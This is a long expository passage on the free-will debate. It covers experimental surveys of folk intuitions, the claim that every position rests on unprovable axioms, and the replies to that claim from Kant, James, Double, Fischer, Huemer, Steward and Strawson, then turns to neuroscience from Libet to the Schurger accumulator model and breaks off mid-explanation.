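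The researchers recruited people in the United States online and gave each of them one of twelve versions of the supercomputer or repeating-universe story. They analyzed answers from 1,296 people, after excluding those who didn't finish or who failed a comprehension check. Some versions replaced the human with a robot, because the researchers expected people to read more indeterminism into human choices than into a robot's. People then rated how far they agreed with various statements, including that Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will and that there was at least a slight chance he wouldn't rob it, despite the computer's prediction. Someone who agrees with both is imagining a world where the robbery wasn't certain, so their answers don't show that they think free will is compatible with determinism. The researchers found that such answers were common and largely explained why people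 seemed to be compatibilists.

Some of their statements are better tests of intrusion than others. They also asked whether it was possible for Jeremy to do something else at the time. A compatibilist who takes this to mean only that he would have done something else if he had chosen to can agree without misreading the scenario. Agreement that there was a slight chance he would not rob the bank is stronger evidence of intrusion, although a few people may just have doubted the computer's prediction.

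The same person can apparently make both mistakes. In a reply to Knobe's post, Samuel Murray (not the Murray of the bypassing study) described such answers from a study he did with Nadelhoffer and Elise Dykhuis. A fair number of people agreed both that a character would do something no matter what and that there was a slight chance he could have chosen not to, even if everything before the decision had been exactly the same. Murray concludes that people who haven't taken a philosophy class have no concept of determinism, and so no view about whether it rules out free will.

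Knobe thinks ordinary speakers have conflicting intuitions, much as philosophers do before they try to resolve them. Murray agrees that inconsistent answers alone can't show which of their views is right. On either view, though, ordinary usage doesn't give a clear answer to the question that divides compatibilists from incompatibilists.

### Forks in the road

According to *Conceptualizations of Addiction and Moral Responsibility*, when psychologists asked people what they mean by free will without first describing a deterministic universe, people essentially meant choices that internal and external circumstances don't constrain. Compatibilists and incompatibilists could both accept that description, because they disagree about whether being determined is a kind of constraint.

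List says that common sense represents a free choice as a fork in the road, where the agent could go either way. As evidence, he cites a 2025 study by Mark Carstensen and colleagues, *Dualists and physicalists agree, free will is incompatible with determinism*. The fork helps List against compatibilists who think that freedom doesn't require alternatives, but the conclusion in the study's title is awkward for him because he is a compatibilist too. He can say that people mean a fork at the level of the agent, which could exist even if physics were deterministic. But if people who accept the fork also say that determinism would remove it, they seem to mean a different kind of fork. In the jogging case, most people thought that Jeremy jogged freely and most thought that he couldn't have chosen not to, which also fits badly with the idea of a fork.

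### Whether usage settles the matter

Nahmias and colleagues don't think a clear result from better surveys would prove either side right, but they do think it would affect which side has to argue for its view. Incompatibilists say that free will requires something extra, such as undetermined choices, so they need a reason for requiring it. Nahmias and colleagues compare incompatibilists to someone who says that nothing counts as an action unless non-physical beliefs and desires caused it. If ordinary speakers don't have such a requirement, it isn't clear why a theory should.

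Incompatibilists could answer that "free will" is a technical term for them, as "validity" is for logicians. But philosophers mostly care about the kind of free will that matters for praise and blame, and Nahmias and colleagues point out that it would be strange if that kind had nothing to do with how people praise and blame each other.

How much a survey could settle depends on what makes "free will" refer to one thing rather than another. According to the paradigm-case argument, clear everyday cases do. In the 1950s, Antony Flew gave the example of a smiling bridegroom who marries the woman he wants to marry, under no pressure from anyone. Flew argued that we learn what "of his own free will" means from cases like this, so it would make no sense to say that nobody ever acts of his own free will, whatever scientists discover about the causes of human actions.

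Van Inwagen objected with a story in which Martians secretly put a device in every baby's brain, and the device settles every decision the person will ever make. If we discovered this, it would be natural to say that the bridegroom had never been free, even though he had seemed a perfect example of someone acting freely. Pilot studies by Nahmias and colleagues give a little evidence that ordinary speakers would agree. Almost everyone said that a person was neither free nor responsible if someone else had manipulated his brain to make him deliberate and act in a certain way. So whether a normal-looking choice counts as free can depend on its hidden causes. This is a good objection to Flew, but it doesn't show that a choice is unfree if its causes are merely deterministic. Nahmias and colleagues think the contrast with the Jeremy case suggests that people don't see determinism as a kind of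 manipulation, whereas Pereboom's argument about Professor Plum depends on treating the two alike.

Another possibility is that "free will" names a natural kind, as "water" and "gold" do. People who had false beliefs about what water was were still talking about H₂O. Hilary Putnam thought that if we discovered that all cats were robots controlled from Mars, we should say that cats had turned out to be robots, not that cats had never existed. In 1996 Mark Heller applied the same reasoning to free will. Even if everyone believes that free choices are undetermined, they may be wrong about the choices they call free.

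On this view, surveys show what people believe about free will, which may not be what free will is. To find that out, scientists would have to study the choices people call free and see what they have in common. They might find a single psychological capacity, or several that have little to do with each other, just as "jade" turned out to name two different minerals. "Free will" might also refer to nothing, like "witch". People accused real women of being witches, but the right conclusion was that there were no witches, because none of the women had magical powers.

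Whether speakers treat "free will" like "cat" or "witch" is a fact about usage. If the natural-kind view is right, people should be more willing to accept free will in a deterministic universe when they think of that universe as their own. In 2008, Adina Roskies and Shaun Nichols reported a similar result for responsibility, which people accepted more readily in a deterministic universe described as ours. This effect may also help explain why Jeremy, who lives in our future, was judged free or responsible more often than people in general in Universe A. It doesn't explain the judgments about Jill, whose repeating universe isn't obviously ours.

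Manuel Vargas thinks that the ordinary concept of free will is partly mistaken and that we should change it. In *Building Better Beings* (2013), he separates what people think about free will and responsibility from what they ought to think. In his view, ordinary thinking includes some libertarian ideas that we have no good reason to believe are true of us. But he thinks praise and blame are still worth keeping because they help people recognise moral considerations and act on them, and we can use "free will" for the abilities they need to do this. Morris says that Vargas's position amounts to a kind of compatibilism. Unlike Ayer, Vargas doesn't claim that his account is what people meant all along.

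Ayer himself objected to reconciling freedom with determinism by changing what "freedom" means. Vargas can answer that not every change in meaning is like using "horse" to mean "sparrow". "Atom" once meant something indivisible, but physicists kept the word after they learned to split atoms because it was still useful for the same purposes. A revised concept of free will would likewise have to serve the purposes we need the old one for.

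People disagree about what we need the concept of free will for. Vargas's revised concept is enough if we need it only to tell competent adults from sleepwalkers. But if we need it to justify making people suffer because they deserve it in the basic sense, a sceptic will say that the revised concept can't do this and that Vargas has changed the subject.

Nahmias and colleagues argue that only compatibilists can easily propose revising the ordinary concept of free will, because it is hard to see why anyone would make the concept more demanding than ordinary speakers do. Pereboom could give a moral reason. If "free will" meant the control that basic desert requires, and people learned that nobody has it, they might stop wanting offenders to suffer for its own sake. Whether that would be an improvement depends on whether offenders deserve to suffer, and surveys measure only people's opinions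 about that.

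## The argument that every side rests on unprovable premises, and the compatibilist reply

Arguments about free will often end with someone admitting that they have nothing more to say. Galen Strawson reaches that point over just punishment, van Inwagen over what people can do if determinism is true, and Pereboom accepts that his cases can't force compatibilists to agree with him. It is tempting to conclude that each side simply assumed what it needed from the start. As an argument, this goes:

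1. Every position on free will needs at least one premise that nobody can establish by logic or by evidence that all sides accept.
2. A premise like that is an axiom, which people adopt without showing that it is true.
3. Nobody can show that adopting one axiom is more reasonable than adopting a rival one.
4. So nobody can show that any position on free will is more reasonable than the others.

Each of the traditional positions has an obvious candidate for its axiom:

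- **Libertarianism:** People sometimes control choices that the past and the laws of nature leave open.
- **Hard determinism:** Every event, including every human choice, follows from the past and the laws.
- **Compatibilism:** Someone who acts for her own reasons and without compulsion has all the control she needs to deserve blame, even if the past and the laws settled what she would do.

Libertarians and hard determinists also assume that nobody can do anything that would have required a different past or different laws of nature. Compatibilists who think people can do otherwise in a deterministic world have to deny this.

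If this argument is right, Hume was wrong to think the dispute is about words. The two sides understand each other and really disagree, but they cannot find out who is right.

### Kant's two proofs

Kant described a deadlock of this kind in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1787). An antinomy is a pair of conflicting claims that both seem provable, and his third antinomy is about freedom. The thesis is that the laws of nature can't account for everything that happens, so there must also be free causes. The antithesis is that there is no freedom, and everything happens according to the laws of nature. Kant argues for each by assuming the other and trying to derive something absurd.

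To prove the thesis, Kant supposes that everything that happens has a cause in some earlier state. That state must itself have come about, because if it had always existed, its effect would always have existed too. So it had an earlier cause, which had a still earlier one, and the series has no beginning. But the laws of nature require a sufficient cause for everything, and he thinks that an incomplete series can't provide one. Something must therefore be able to start a series of events without an earlier cause determining it to do so.

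To prove the antithesis, Kant supposes that such a free cause exists. Before it acts, it is in a state of not acting, and nothing in that state causes the action. He thinks our experience forms a unified whole only because laws connect each state with the one before, so we could never find such freedom in experience.

Kant gives proofs of both the thesis and the antithesis, whereas the argument from axioms would lead us to expect bare assumptions. But each proof has a premise that an opponent could reject. Someone who doubts the thesis can say that if each event is sufficiently caused by the one before it, nothing is left to explain, even if the series never began. Someone who doubts the antithesis can say that probabilistic laws would connect one state with the next without determining which state follows.

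Kant also explained why people take sides without any special insight. He thought that someone who considered only the arguments would believe in free will one day and think it an illusion the next, but would choose a side based on practical interests as soon as they had to act. He thought that morality and religion give people an interest in the thesis, while the antithesis appeals to those who want to keep investigating nature without limits.

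Kant thought that both sides could be right, not that the question has no answer. In his view, natural laws govern the world as it appears to us, while freedom might belong to things as they are in themselves. According to *The Third Antinomy Resolved*, however, he didn't claim to have shown on theoretical grounds that freedom is even logically possible.

### James's two streets

In his 1884 lecture *The Dilemma of Determinism*, William James argued that no outside evidence could decide between determinism and indeterminism. Both sides agree about what happened, he said, and disagree only about whether something else could have happened instead. He didn't see how facts about what happened could settle that.

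James imagined walking home from the lecture along Divinity Avenue, then having the universe reset to the moment he left and taking Oxford Street instead. A determinist has to say that one of these walks was impossible all along. But nobody could tell which one by watching, since either would seem to follow naturally from what came before. James therefore argued that we couldn't tell an undetermined choice from a determined one. Van Inwagen later used replays to argue that an undetermined choice looks like chance.

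James concluded that "different faiths or postulates" divide the two sides. Some people find the world more rational with open possibilities in it, and others without them. He thought the principle of causality was also a postulate, a demand that we make of the world. He therefore hoped only to persuade some of his audience to assume that the will is free and act accordingly, and didn't try to prove it.

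James is right that watching someone walk home by one route can't show whether another was possible. But we often have good evidence about things that never happen. Engineers can know that a bridge would collapse under a certain load without putting that load on it, because they have tested the theory in other cases. Similarly, strong evidence for a particular set of laws would be evidence about whether those laws allow one future or several. Such evidence may be very hard to get, since a deterministic model and a random one can fit the same data. That difficulty is a better reason for doubt than James's, but it doesn't make determinism or indeterminism a matter of faith.

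James wouldn't have accepted the argument from axioms. He assumed that if one picture of the world seems more rational overall than another, we are entitled to think it is closer to the truth. He wanted moral demands to count in that judgment as well as scientific ones.

### Stalemates

Fischer describes a more limited kind of deadlock, which he calls a dialectical stalemate. One side uses examples to support a principle. The other side accepts the examples but says they support only a weaker principle that doesn't entail the controversial conclusion. More examples don't help, because any example that required the stronger principle would be one the two sides already disagreed about.

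Fischer accepted van Inwagen's example of the faster-than-light spaceship but not the premise about the laws of nature that it was meant to support.

When the two sides reach a stalemate over one principle, they may still be able to make progress on the wider dispute without settling it. Fischer himself argues that moral responsibility doesn't require the ability to do otherwise, so we can leave the principle undecided.

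### Double's four conceptions of philosophy

The philosopher Richard Double defends something close to the full argument in *Metaphilosophy and Free Will* (1996). He thinks nobody can resolve disputes about free will, even in principle, because the people involved want different things from philosophy. In a review of the book, Fischer (1999) summarises the four "metaphilosophies" that Double distinguishes:

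- **Conversation:** Philosophy contributes to intellectual life without making claims about ultimate reality.
- **Praxis:** Philosophy should make people better, which could mean morally better or just happier.
- **Underpinnings:** Philosophy should support something else, such as common sense, religion, the law or science. It can criticise the details but not reject the whole.
- **Worldview construction:** Philosophy should describe reality as accurately as it can.

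Suppose that hard determinism would make it unjust to punish people on the grounds that they deserve it. Someone who wants philosophy to support the law might reject hard determinism for that reason, while someone who wants only an accurate description of reality would say that the law may have to change.

Double thinks that people move from these general views to theories of free will through more specific principles. People's principles differ on how much evidence a belief needs, whether scientific theories are true descriptions or just useful tools, how readily to believe in new kinds of things, how strict explanations must be, and whether there is a gap between facts and values. For example, someone reluctant to believe in new kinds of things will probably find agent causation hard to accept. Double argues that since nobody can prove the metaphilosophies or the principles, nobody can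 prove the theories that depend on them.

He gives two reasons why nobody can prove a metaphilosophy. A metaphilosophy depends partly on what a person wants philosophy to do, and he thinks desires have no objective basis. Philosophers have also disagreed about the nature of philosophy for so long that he thinks it unreasonable to hope they will settle the question. The most anyone can do is make what the publisher's description of the book calls a "desire-based case" for a whole package of views.

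Double himself starts from the view that philosophy is continuous with science. He demands good evidence, accepts few kinds of things as real, and separates facts from values. On this basis he argues that "free will" and "moral responsibility" don't refer to anything objective. On his view, when the flatmate says that Allison was responsible for the mess on the carpet, she is expressing an attitude, not describing a feature of Allison.

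### Unproved but not unsupported

Determinism is a contingent claim about the laws of nature, not an axiom. We may never find out whether it is true, but the same goes for the claim that there is life in other galaxies. The libertarian's claim that some choices are undetermined is also contingent, and Balaguer treats it as an open question about what happens in the brain. Nobody has settled either claim, but that doesn't make them impossible to settle, as calling them axioms implies.

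Claims about what freedom or desert requires better fit the description of unprovable premises, since it is hard to imagine an experiment that would test them. But they can gain or lose support even if nobody can prove them, and philosophers have given some of them up in response to counterexamples. Van Inwagen gave up his original rule beta because of a counterexample about an untossed coin, and many compatibilists gave up the simple conditional analysis because of one about a bowl of candy. In each case, people abandoned something that would have helped their side, for reasons that the other side could also accept.

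One claim can also be more reasonable than another even if nobody can prove either. I can't prove to a determined sceptic that I am not a brain in a vat with false experiences, but it is still more reasonable to believe in tables and chairs. In his chapter of *Free Will and Theism*, edited by Timpe and Speak (2016), Fischer suggests judging views on free will by weighing their benefits against their drawbacks. Careful people may weigh these differently, so more than one position may turn out to be reasonable, but it doesn't follow that all positions are equally reasonable.

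Double could answer that people weigh the drawbacks differently because they want different things from philosophy. This is surely true sometimes. But wanting a comforting theory doesn't give anyone, including the person who wants it, a reason to think it is true. The untossed coin is also a problem for rule beta whether philosophy is a conversation or a branch of science.

### Double's own thesis

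Philosophers who disagree about knowledge, the mind or morality also rely on premises they can't prove and want different things from philosophy. If that made every theory of free will as reasonable as every other, the same would be true of theories in most of philosophy.

The same would be true of Double's thesis, because many philosophers would dispute his claim that desires have no objective basis. Double can accept part of this, because he offers his view of free will to people who want philosophy to be continuous with science and doesn't claim to prove that they should want that.

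But Double means everyone to accept his claim that the disputes are unsolvable. If the claim is just another part of his package, people with different desires have no reason to accept it. Otherwise, philosophers can sometimes show that one philosophical claim is more reasonable than another, and Double needs a further argument that they can't do so with free will. *Metaethical Subjectivism*, Metapsychology's review of one of his later books, makes the related complaint that Double denies objective values exist, yet a view about what philosophy ought to aim at shapes his whole argument.

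### Fischer's answer about Frankfurt cases

Fischer agrees with Double that some disputes about free will are intractable for the reason Double gives, but thinks Double is wrong about others. One of Double's examples is the dispute over Frankfurt's story about Black, who would have made Jones commit a crime if Jones hadn't decided to commit it himself.

Double thinks that philosophers who find such stories impressive have fallen for "a clever metaphilosophical maneuver". The stories lead us to assume, as we do in everyday life, that people are responsible unless something unusual excuses them. Black does nothing, so Jones seems to have no excuse. But the incompatibilist is questioning that everyday assumption. If we don't know whether anyone is responsible in a deterministic world, we don't know whether Jones is.

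Fischer replies that we can explain the dispute by distinguishing two kinds of freedom, the freedom to do otherwise and the freedom people exercise when they act freely. He thinks Frankfurt's stories make it plausible that responsibility requires only the latter. The stories don't settle the separate question of whether determinism stops people from acting freely in some way other than by removing the freedom to do otherwise, and their defenders needn't claim that they do.

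This seems like a better explanation than Double's. Philosophers have argued about whether Black could know in time what Jones was going to decide, and have designed new cases in response, without discussing what philosophy is for. The two sides might not agree on an answer to Fischer's separate question about acting freely, but his reply shows that Double diagnosed a deadlock too early.

### An attempt at proof

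The argument from axioms would fail at once if someone proved one of the positions from premises that everyone accepts. The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks he can at least disprove hard determinism in this way. He takes it to imply that, at any time, there is only one thing a person can do. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. We should believe only what is true.
2. If someone should do something, they can do it.
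3. If hard determinism is true, people do everything that they can do.
4. So if hard determinism is true, people do everything that they should do.
5. So if hard determinism is true, people believe only what is true.
6. Huemer believes that he has free will.
7. So if hard determinism is true, Huemer has free will.
8. But if hard determinism is true, nobody has free will. So hard determinism is false.

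The basic idea goes back to Epicurus, who said that someone who thinks everything happens by necessity can't criticise people who disagree, because the disagreement also happens by necessity. Huemer expects hard determinists to reply that there is nothing anyone should do. He answers that anyone who tries to reason about a question already assumes they should avoid false beliefs about it.

Compatibilists could accept the whole argument, because they don't think determinism leaves people only one thing they can do. So even if the argument works, it doesn't show that the laws of nature are indeterministic.

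Huemer's argument relies on the claim that people sometimes believe things they shouldn't, and must therefore have been able not to believe them. His own belief in free will also matters little to it. Some people believe that the earth is flat, so the same steps would show that if hard determinism is true, the earth is flat.

The weakest part of the argument is the word "should". A juror who hears convincing but false testimony may form a false belief without doing anything she shouldn't. Huemer is willing to say instead that we should believe only what our evidence best supports. The argument then shows only that if hard determinism is true, the evidence best supports Huemer's belief in free will. That would be embarrassing for hard determinists, but it isn't a contradiction, since well-supported beliefs can be false.

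Huemer could point out that people also believe things against the evidence, which they shouldn't do. But a hard determinist can treat "should" here as a standard for judging beliefs. A clock should show the right time, and a stopped clock fails that standard even though it can't meet it. Huemer denies that "should" ever applies to the impossible, but Pereboom already uses "ought" to recommend things without implying that people can do them. Everyone who reasons needs some standard for beliefs, but a hard determinist can deny that everyone is always able to meet it. So the proof relies on a premise that its opponents have reason to reject.

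### What compatibilists can leave to physicists

Compatibilists begin their reply to the claim that every side rests on unprovable premises by noting that their view requires neither determinism nor indeterminism. They can therefore wait for evidence about which is true.

Fischer thinks this is an advantage. He imagines a group of respected scientists announcing a new theory that the past and the laws of nature fully explain every event. He doesn't find it plausible that we should then stop resenting and forgiving people, or stop regarding our friends and families as persons. If libertarianism is true, though, the announcement seems to mean that nobody has ever been responsible for anything.

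He accepts that responsibility depends on facts, such as whether Allison was asleep or had a brain tumour. But he finds it strange that it should depend on whether the laws of nature give events probabilities of 100% or only 99%. Our status as free agents would then, in Fischer's phrase, "hang on a thread".

This counts against libertarianism, but how much depends on whether we share Fischer's intuition, which he admits he can't fully explain. Even if we share it, being sure that people are responsible while leaving determinism open is different from holding that the two could exist together, as Cain (2019) points out in *Free Will, Resiliency and Flip-flopping*. Someone can be sure there is water in her glass without knowing whether water contains oxygen, but it doesn't follow that there could be water without oxygen.

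### Libertarians who would change their minds

Van Inwagen says that if scientists convinced him that determinism was true, he would keep his belief in responsibility by giving up rule beta and becoming a compatibilist.

Fischer calls this "metaphysical flip-flopping". He can't see what determinism has to do with whether beta is true. Fischer thinks that if van Inwagen would have a good reason to reject beta after the scientists' announcement, van Inwagen should have the same reason now. The announcement would show that van Inwagen had made a mistake somewhere, but the mistake might have been believing in free will.

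In *Strawsonian Optimism for Libertarians* (2025), Helen Steward defends this kind of change of mind. She thinks that all action, not just free action, involves settling something that wasn't already settled, and that animals do this as well as people. She argues that determinism is false because there are agents, and there would be none if it were true. She accepts that physicists might one day establish whether determinism is true, but not that only they could.

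If they did prove determinism, she would become a compatibilist about agency, because she is more certain that agents exist than that determinism would rule them out. This may look inconsistent, since she now says that there would be no agents if determinism were true. Steward compares two claims about the Kennedy assassination:

- If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

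We can accept that if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did, and still deny that if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have. The first claim is about what to conclude if we turn out to be wrong about Oswald, while the second is about what would have happened without him. Similarly, Steward can say that if determinism is true, agents exist anyway, but that if determinism *had been* true, there would have been no agents.

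Helen Beebee pointed out to her that we would change our minds about Oswald because of new evidence about the shooting, whereas a libertarian would have to abandon a philosophical argument without finding anything wrong with it except that its result is unwelcome.

Steward doesn't see why the evidence of a mistake has to be independent in this way. In her example, if the stuff in rivers and seas had been some other chemical, XYZ, it wouldn't have been water. But if we discovered that it really is XYZ, we would conclude that water is XYZ, not that there is no water. She thinks we can pick out agency by pointing to examples of it, as we do with water. She also thinks van Inwagen is less able to say this, because he explains free will in terms of what people could have done.

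Steward seems right that her position is consistent. Her claim that determinism is about as unlikely as being a brain in a vat is harder to accept, since most philosophers reject her view that determinism would rule out agency. She admits that thousands of intelligent people disagree with her, and says this is one reason to consider what she would do if she were wrong.

Steward's position is a problem for Fischer's argument because it allows a libertarian to keep believing in agents, and perhaps in responsibility, whatever physicists discover. It is a bigger problem for the argument from axioms, because Steward is more confident of one of her premises than of the other and says what evidence would make her give one up.

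### Blame without outside proof

Peter Strawson gave compatibilists a more radical reply to the argument from axioms, which is that holding people responsible doesn't require the kind of proof that every side is said to lack. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), he describes a dispute between "pessimists", who think that determinism would leave blame and punishment unjustified, and "optimists", who think it wouldn't. Many optimists of his time justified punishment by its good effects. Strawson agreed with the pessimists that this left out something important, but he didn't think it was indeterminism.

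Strawson thought the optimists had left out attitudes such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness, which are natural responses to how people treat us. We already have ways of deciding when these attitudes are out of place. For example, Allison's flatmate might stop resenting her after learning that she had been ill all evening. But Strawson argued that determinism isn't the kind of consideration that excuses people, as Russell and Deery explain in *The Philosophy of Free Will* (2012).

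We can ask whether a particular person deserves resentment, but Strawson didn't think we could ask whether the whole framework of attitudes like resentment is justified, because it is part of human life. *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* quotes him as saying that the framework "neither calls for, nor permits, an external 'rational' justification". He thought that if we could choose whether to keep it, the rational way to decide would be to consider how human life would be better or worse without it, and that the truth of determinism wouldn't matter.

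If Strawson is right, compatibilists don't need an axiom to justify blame in general. But it isn't clear why we can't question the framework. Steward asks why it couldn't depend on beliefs that turn out to be false, even if we could never give it up and would be worse off without it. Similarly, Russell and Deery point out that someone who appeals to what people can't help believing or couldn't bear to lose is inviting us to ignore the sceptic, not refuting him.

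The attitudes may also be less stable than Strawson thought. Gary Watson discusses Robert Harris, a murderer who suffered terrible abuse and neglect as a child. Readers are likely to feel outrage at what Harris did, but they may no longer be sure what to feel when they learn about his childhood. They can have these doubts without stepping outside the framework, and sceptics such as Pereboom can try to extend them to everyone else.

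In *Minimal Optimism*, Emilsson (2024) develops Strawson's approach by arguing that creatures like us need some concept of responsibility, whether or not determinism is true. This is quite plausible, because people who live together have to be able to tell each other when one of them has done something wrong. But sceptics can agree, because they deny that people deserve blame in the basic sense, and a concept of responsibility could be useful without including that kind of desert.

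### What compatibilists still assume

Even if a compatibilist does without determinism, ignores the scientists' announcement and refuses to justify blame from the outside, she still has to claim that people who act for their own reasons and without compulsion have enough control to deserve blame. The reply doesn't establish this. Fischer's intuition about the announcement supports it a little, since it suggests that determinism alone wouldn't make us stop blaming people, but a sceptic who already doubts that anyone deserves blame has no reason to share that intuition.

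Independence from physics doesn't favour compatibilists over all their opponents, either. Galen Strawson thinks that nobody is ultimately responsible, whatever the laws of nature are, so findings in physics threaten his view no more than they threaten Fischer's.

The compatibilist could give up this assumption and say only that blame is useful, as Smart did, but then she would no longer be disagreeing with Pereboom about desert. To disagree, she has to say that Professor Plum could deserve to suffer for killing Ms. White even though the past and the laws of nature settled that he would do it. Neither can prove their view from premises the other accepts, but they can still give each other reasons, as McKenna did when he took Pereboom's four cases in reverse order.

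## What neuroscience could show

News reports about the brain and free will tend to run together three claims:

- **No conscious causation:** Conscious intentions don't cause actions.
- **Prediction:** Someone who could see a person's earlier brain activity could predict what that person will choose.
- **Determination:** Earlier events settle what the person will choose.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. If earlier events determined that Allison would stay on the sofa, her intention to stay may have been one of those events. Her flatmate might also have predicted that she would stay from knowing how she behaves in cold weather, without having any view about determinism.

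Almost everyone who believes in free will needs conscious intentions to affect what we do. Balaguer needs Ralph's conscious decision to settle whether he takes the job, and List needs people's intentions to make a difference to their actions. But the claim that conscious intentions do nothing is ambiguous. *Experience and Autonomy* separates the worry that conscious experience has no effect at all from the worry that the brain processes behind it control our actions less often than we suppose. A compatibilist could accept that these processes are in control a good deal less often than we suppose. Markus Schlosser argues that evidence of this sort seems to threaten moral responsibility only until we spell out what responsibility requires.

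| Claim | Who would have a problem | Who could accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious intentions don't cause actions | Libertarians and compatibilists who require conscious control | Hard determinists, hard incompatibilists, impossibilists |
| Earlier brain activity predicts choices better than chance | Balaguer, if the choices are torn and the activity isn't part of the person's conscious reasons | Nearly everyone else |
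| Earlier events determine all choices | Libertarians | Compatibilists and every kind of sceptic |

### Libet's clock

The best-known experiment measured the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity over the brain's motor areas before a self-initiated movement. According to *From Freedom From to Freedom To*, this build-up is hardly visible before any single movement. Researchers therefore record many movements, line up the recordings at the moment each movement starts, and average the activity that came before it.

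In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) compared the start of this build-up with the moment people felt they wanted to move. Six students made a simple hand movement whenever they liked, in series of 40, while watching a spot of light circle a clock face. The spot took 2.56 seconds per revolution (*Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis*). After each movement, the students reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge.

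*Volition and the Brain* puts the average start of the readiness potential at 635 milliseconds before the movement, with a range from 1,200 to 225 milliseconds, and the average urge reported by the students at only about 200 milliseconds before it. The readiness potential came first even in series where the students said every movement had been spontaneous. The researchers concluded that the brain can begin a voluntary act before the person is aware of deciding to act.

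Libet didn't think this ruled out free will. In *Do We Have Free Will?* (1999), he argued that although consciousness doesn't start the act, there is still time for it to veto the act. This position is unstable because, if unconscious activity also comes before a decision to veto, the argument against conscious initiation would also apply to the veto.

Other people have drawn a stronger conclusion, which requires several steps:

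1. In these experiments, people decided to move before they were conscious of deciding.
2. So people probably always decide before they are conscious of deciding.
3. A decision is free only if the person makes it consciously.
4. So probably nobody ever decides freely.

Libet encouraged the generalisation in step 2 by suggesting, in a passage quoted in *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism*, that the findings about simple acts may apply to all consciously intended acts. But wrist movements made for no reason by a few students are a poor sample of human decisions. Step 3 isn't an experimental result, and someone who thinks freedom requires only responsiveness to reasons could reject it.

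Step 1 is also open to doubt. The clock method assumes that people can date an urge to within a fraction of a second. Libet's students also reported when they had become aware of actually moving, and on average they put this about 85 milliseconds before their muscles became active. *Decoding time from space* explains that Libet himself believed people become conscious of a touch about half a second after it happens but experience it as having happened earlier. If people misdate touches by that much, it is odd to trust them to date urges accurately.

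In 2021, Moritz Braun, Janet Wessler and Malte Friese published a meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments. The order of events broadly matched what Libet had reported. But few studies had measured both the start of the brain activity and the reported intention, so the size of the gap between them, which matters most to the argument, remained quite uncertain.

### Predicting which button

Libet's experiment concerned when people moved. In 2008, Chun Siong Soon and colleagues also studied which of two movements people chose. They scanned the brains of 14 people who were asked to press a button with either the left or the right hand whenever they felt like it. A letter on a screen changed every half second, and participants reported which letter was showing when they decided. A computer program then looked for patterns of brain activity that came before left or right presses.

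Activity in the front of the brain predicted which button a person would press up to seven seconds before the reported decision. The predictions were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a later study by the same group, people chose whether to add or subtract two numbers, and predictive activity appeared four seconds before they were aware of choosing. John-Dylan Haynes, one of the researchers, said that "it seems that the brain is making the decision before the person", according to Scientific American.

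A 60% success rate is weak evidence that the brain had already made the decision seven seconds earlier. If it had, and the scanner could see it, the predictions should have been much better. Aaron Schurger, Adina Roskies and Uri Maoz point out in the Scientific American article *Neuroscientists Should Set a High Bar for Evidence against Free Will* that the program might be detecting a tendency toward one option rather than a decision. For example, someone who has just pressed left twice may be inclined to press right next. Brain activity that carries a memory of the last two presses would then predict the next one before the person has decided anything.

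They add that some methods of analysis can accidentally leak information about the choice into the data used to predict it. In their view, anything short of nearly perfect prediction may be ambiguous. That standard may be a little too high, since a program that was right 90% of the time several seconds in advance would be a reason to worry that people decide earlier than they think. Even perfect prediction wouldn't show that the person's reasons played no part in the choice.

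Itzhak Fried and colleagues got closer to such accuracy in 2011 by recording from 1,019 individual neurons while 12 people did a version of Libet's task. The participants were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Many neurons gradually changed how often they fired over the second and a half before the reported urge. Using 256 neurons in the supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements, the researchers could predict an urge 700 milliseconds in advance with more than 80% accuracy.

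The program distinguished activity shortly before an urge from activity well before one; it did not predict which of two options a patient would take. The result is good evidence that something in the brain changes before people report an urge to move. It is weaker evidence that the patients had already decided, because the analysis worked backwards from urges that did occur. To know whether the early changes committed a patient to moving, we would need to know how often similar changes occurred without a movement following.

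### Choices that matter

People usually don't care much whether they press a button with the left hand or the right. Scientific American's *Free Will Is Only an Illusion if You Are, Too* compares such actions to putting one foot in front of the other, and asks whether it is notable that we start them unconsciously. People care more about decisions such as which job to take or whether to marry, but these are hard to study with electrodes because people don't make them dozens of times in a row.

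In 2019, Maoz and colleagues showed 18 people pairs of charities and had them choose one from each pair by pressing a key. In some trials the choice mattered, because the chosen charity stood to receive $1,000 and the other nothing. In the rest, both stood to receive $500 whichever key the person pressed. The usual readiness potential appeared before the choices that made no difference, but was absent or nearly absent before the choices that mattered.

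If this result holds up, the readiness potential, which Libet used as evidence of unconscious decisions, may not come before the decisions we usually want to hold people responsible for. Some other unconscious activity could still come first, so the result wouldn't show that people make those decisions consciously. The evidence on the readiness potential is also mixed. Fong, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes*, cite other studies in which it was larger before deliberate actions than before arbitrary ones.

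### How noise makes a ramp

In 2012, Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene questioned whether the readiness potential reflects a decision. They suggested that when people have no reason to move at any particular moment, random fluctuations in brain activity help determine when they move, and that the movement starts when this activity reaches a threshold.

Their model is called a leaky stochastic accumulator. In each short interval Δt, the level of activity x changes by

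Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

Here, I is a constant push toward moving, present because the participant has agreed to move at some point. The term kx is a leak that pulls x down more strongly the higher x gets. The last term is noise, where ξ is a new random number drawn at each step from a bell curve centred on zero, and c sets the size of the noise. The participant moves shortly after x reaches a threshold θ.

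Without noise, x would settle at I/k, where the push and the leak balance. If that level is below the threshold θ, x would never reach it. With noise, x wanders around I/k, and occasionally a run of upward steps carries it to the threshold. *Nonstationary Stochastic Dynamics Underlie Spontaneous Transitions between Active and Inactive Behavioral States* classifies this as an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, which behaves roughly like a ball constantly jostled at the bottom of a bowl.

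Suppose we line up the recordings by the moment of movement and average them, as Libet did. Activity must be at θ when it triggers a movement, so the average ends at θ. Far enough before the movement, activity could have been anywhere in its usual range, so the average is close to I/k. The average must therefore rise from about I/k to θ before the movement.

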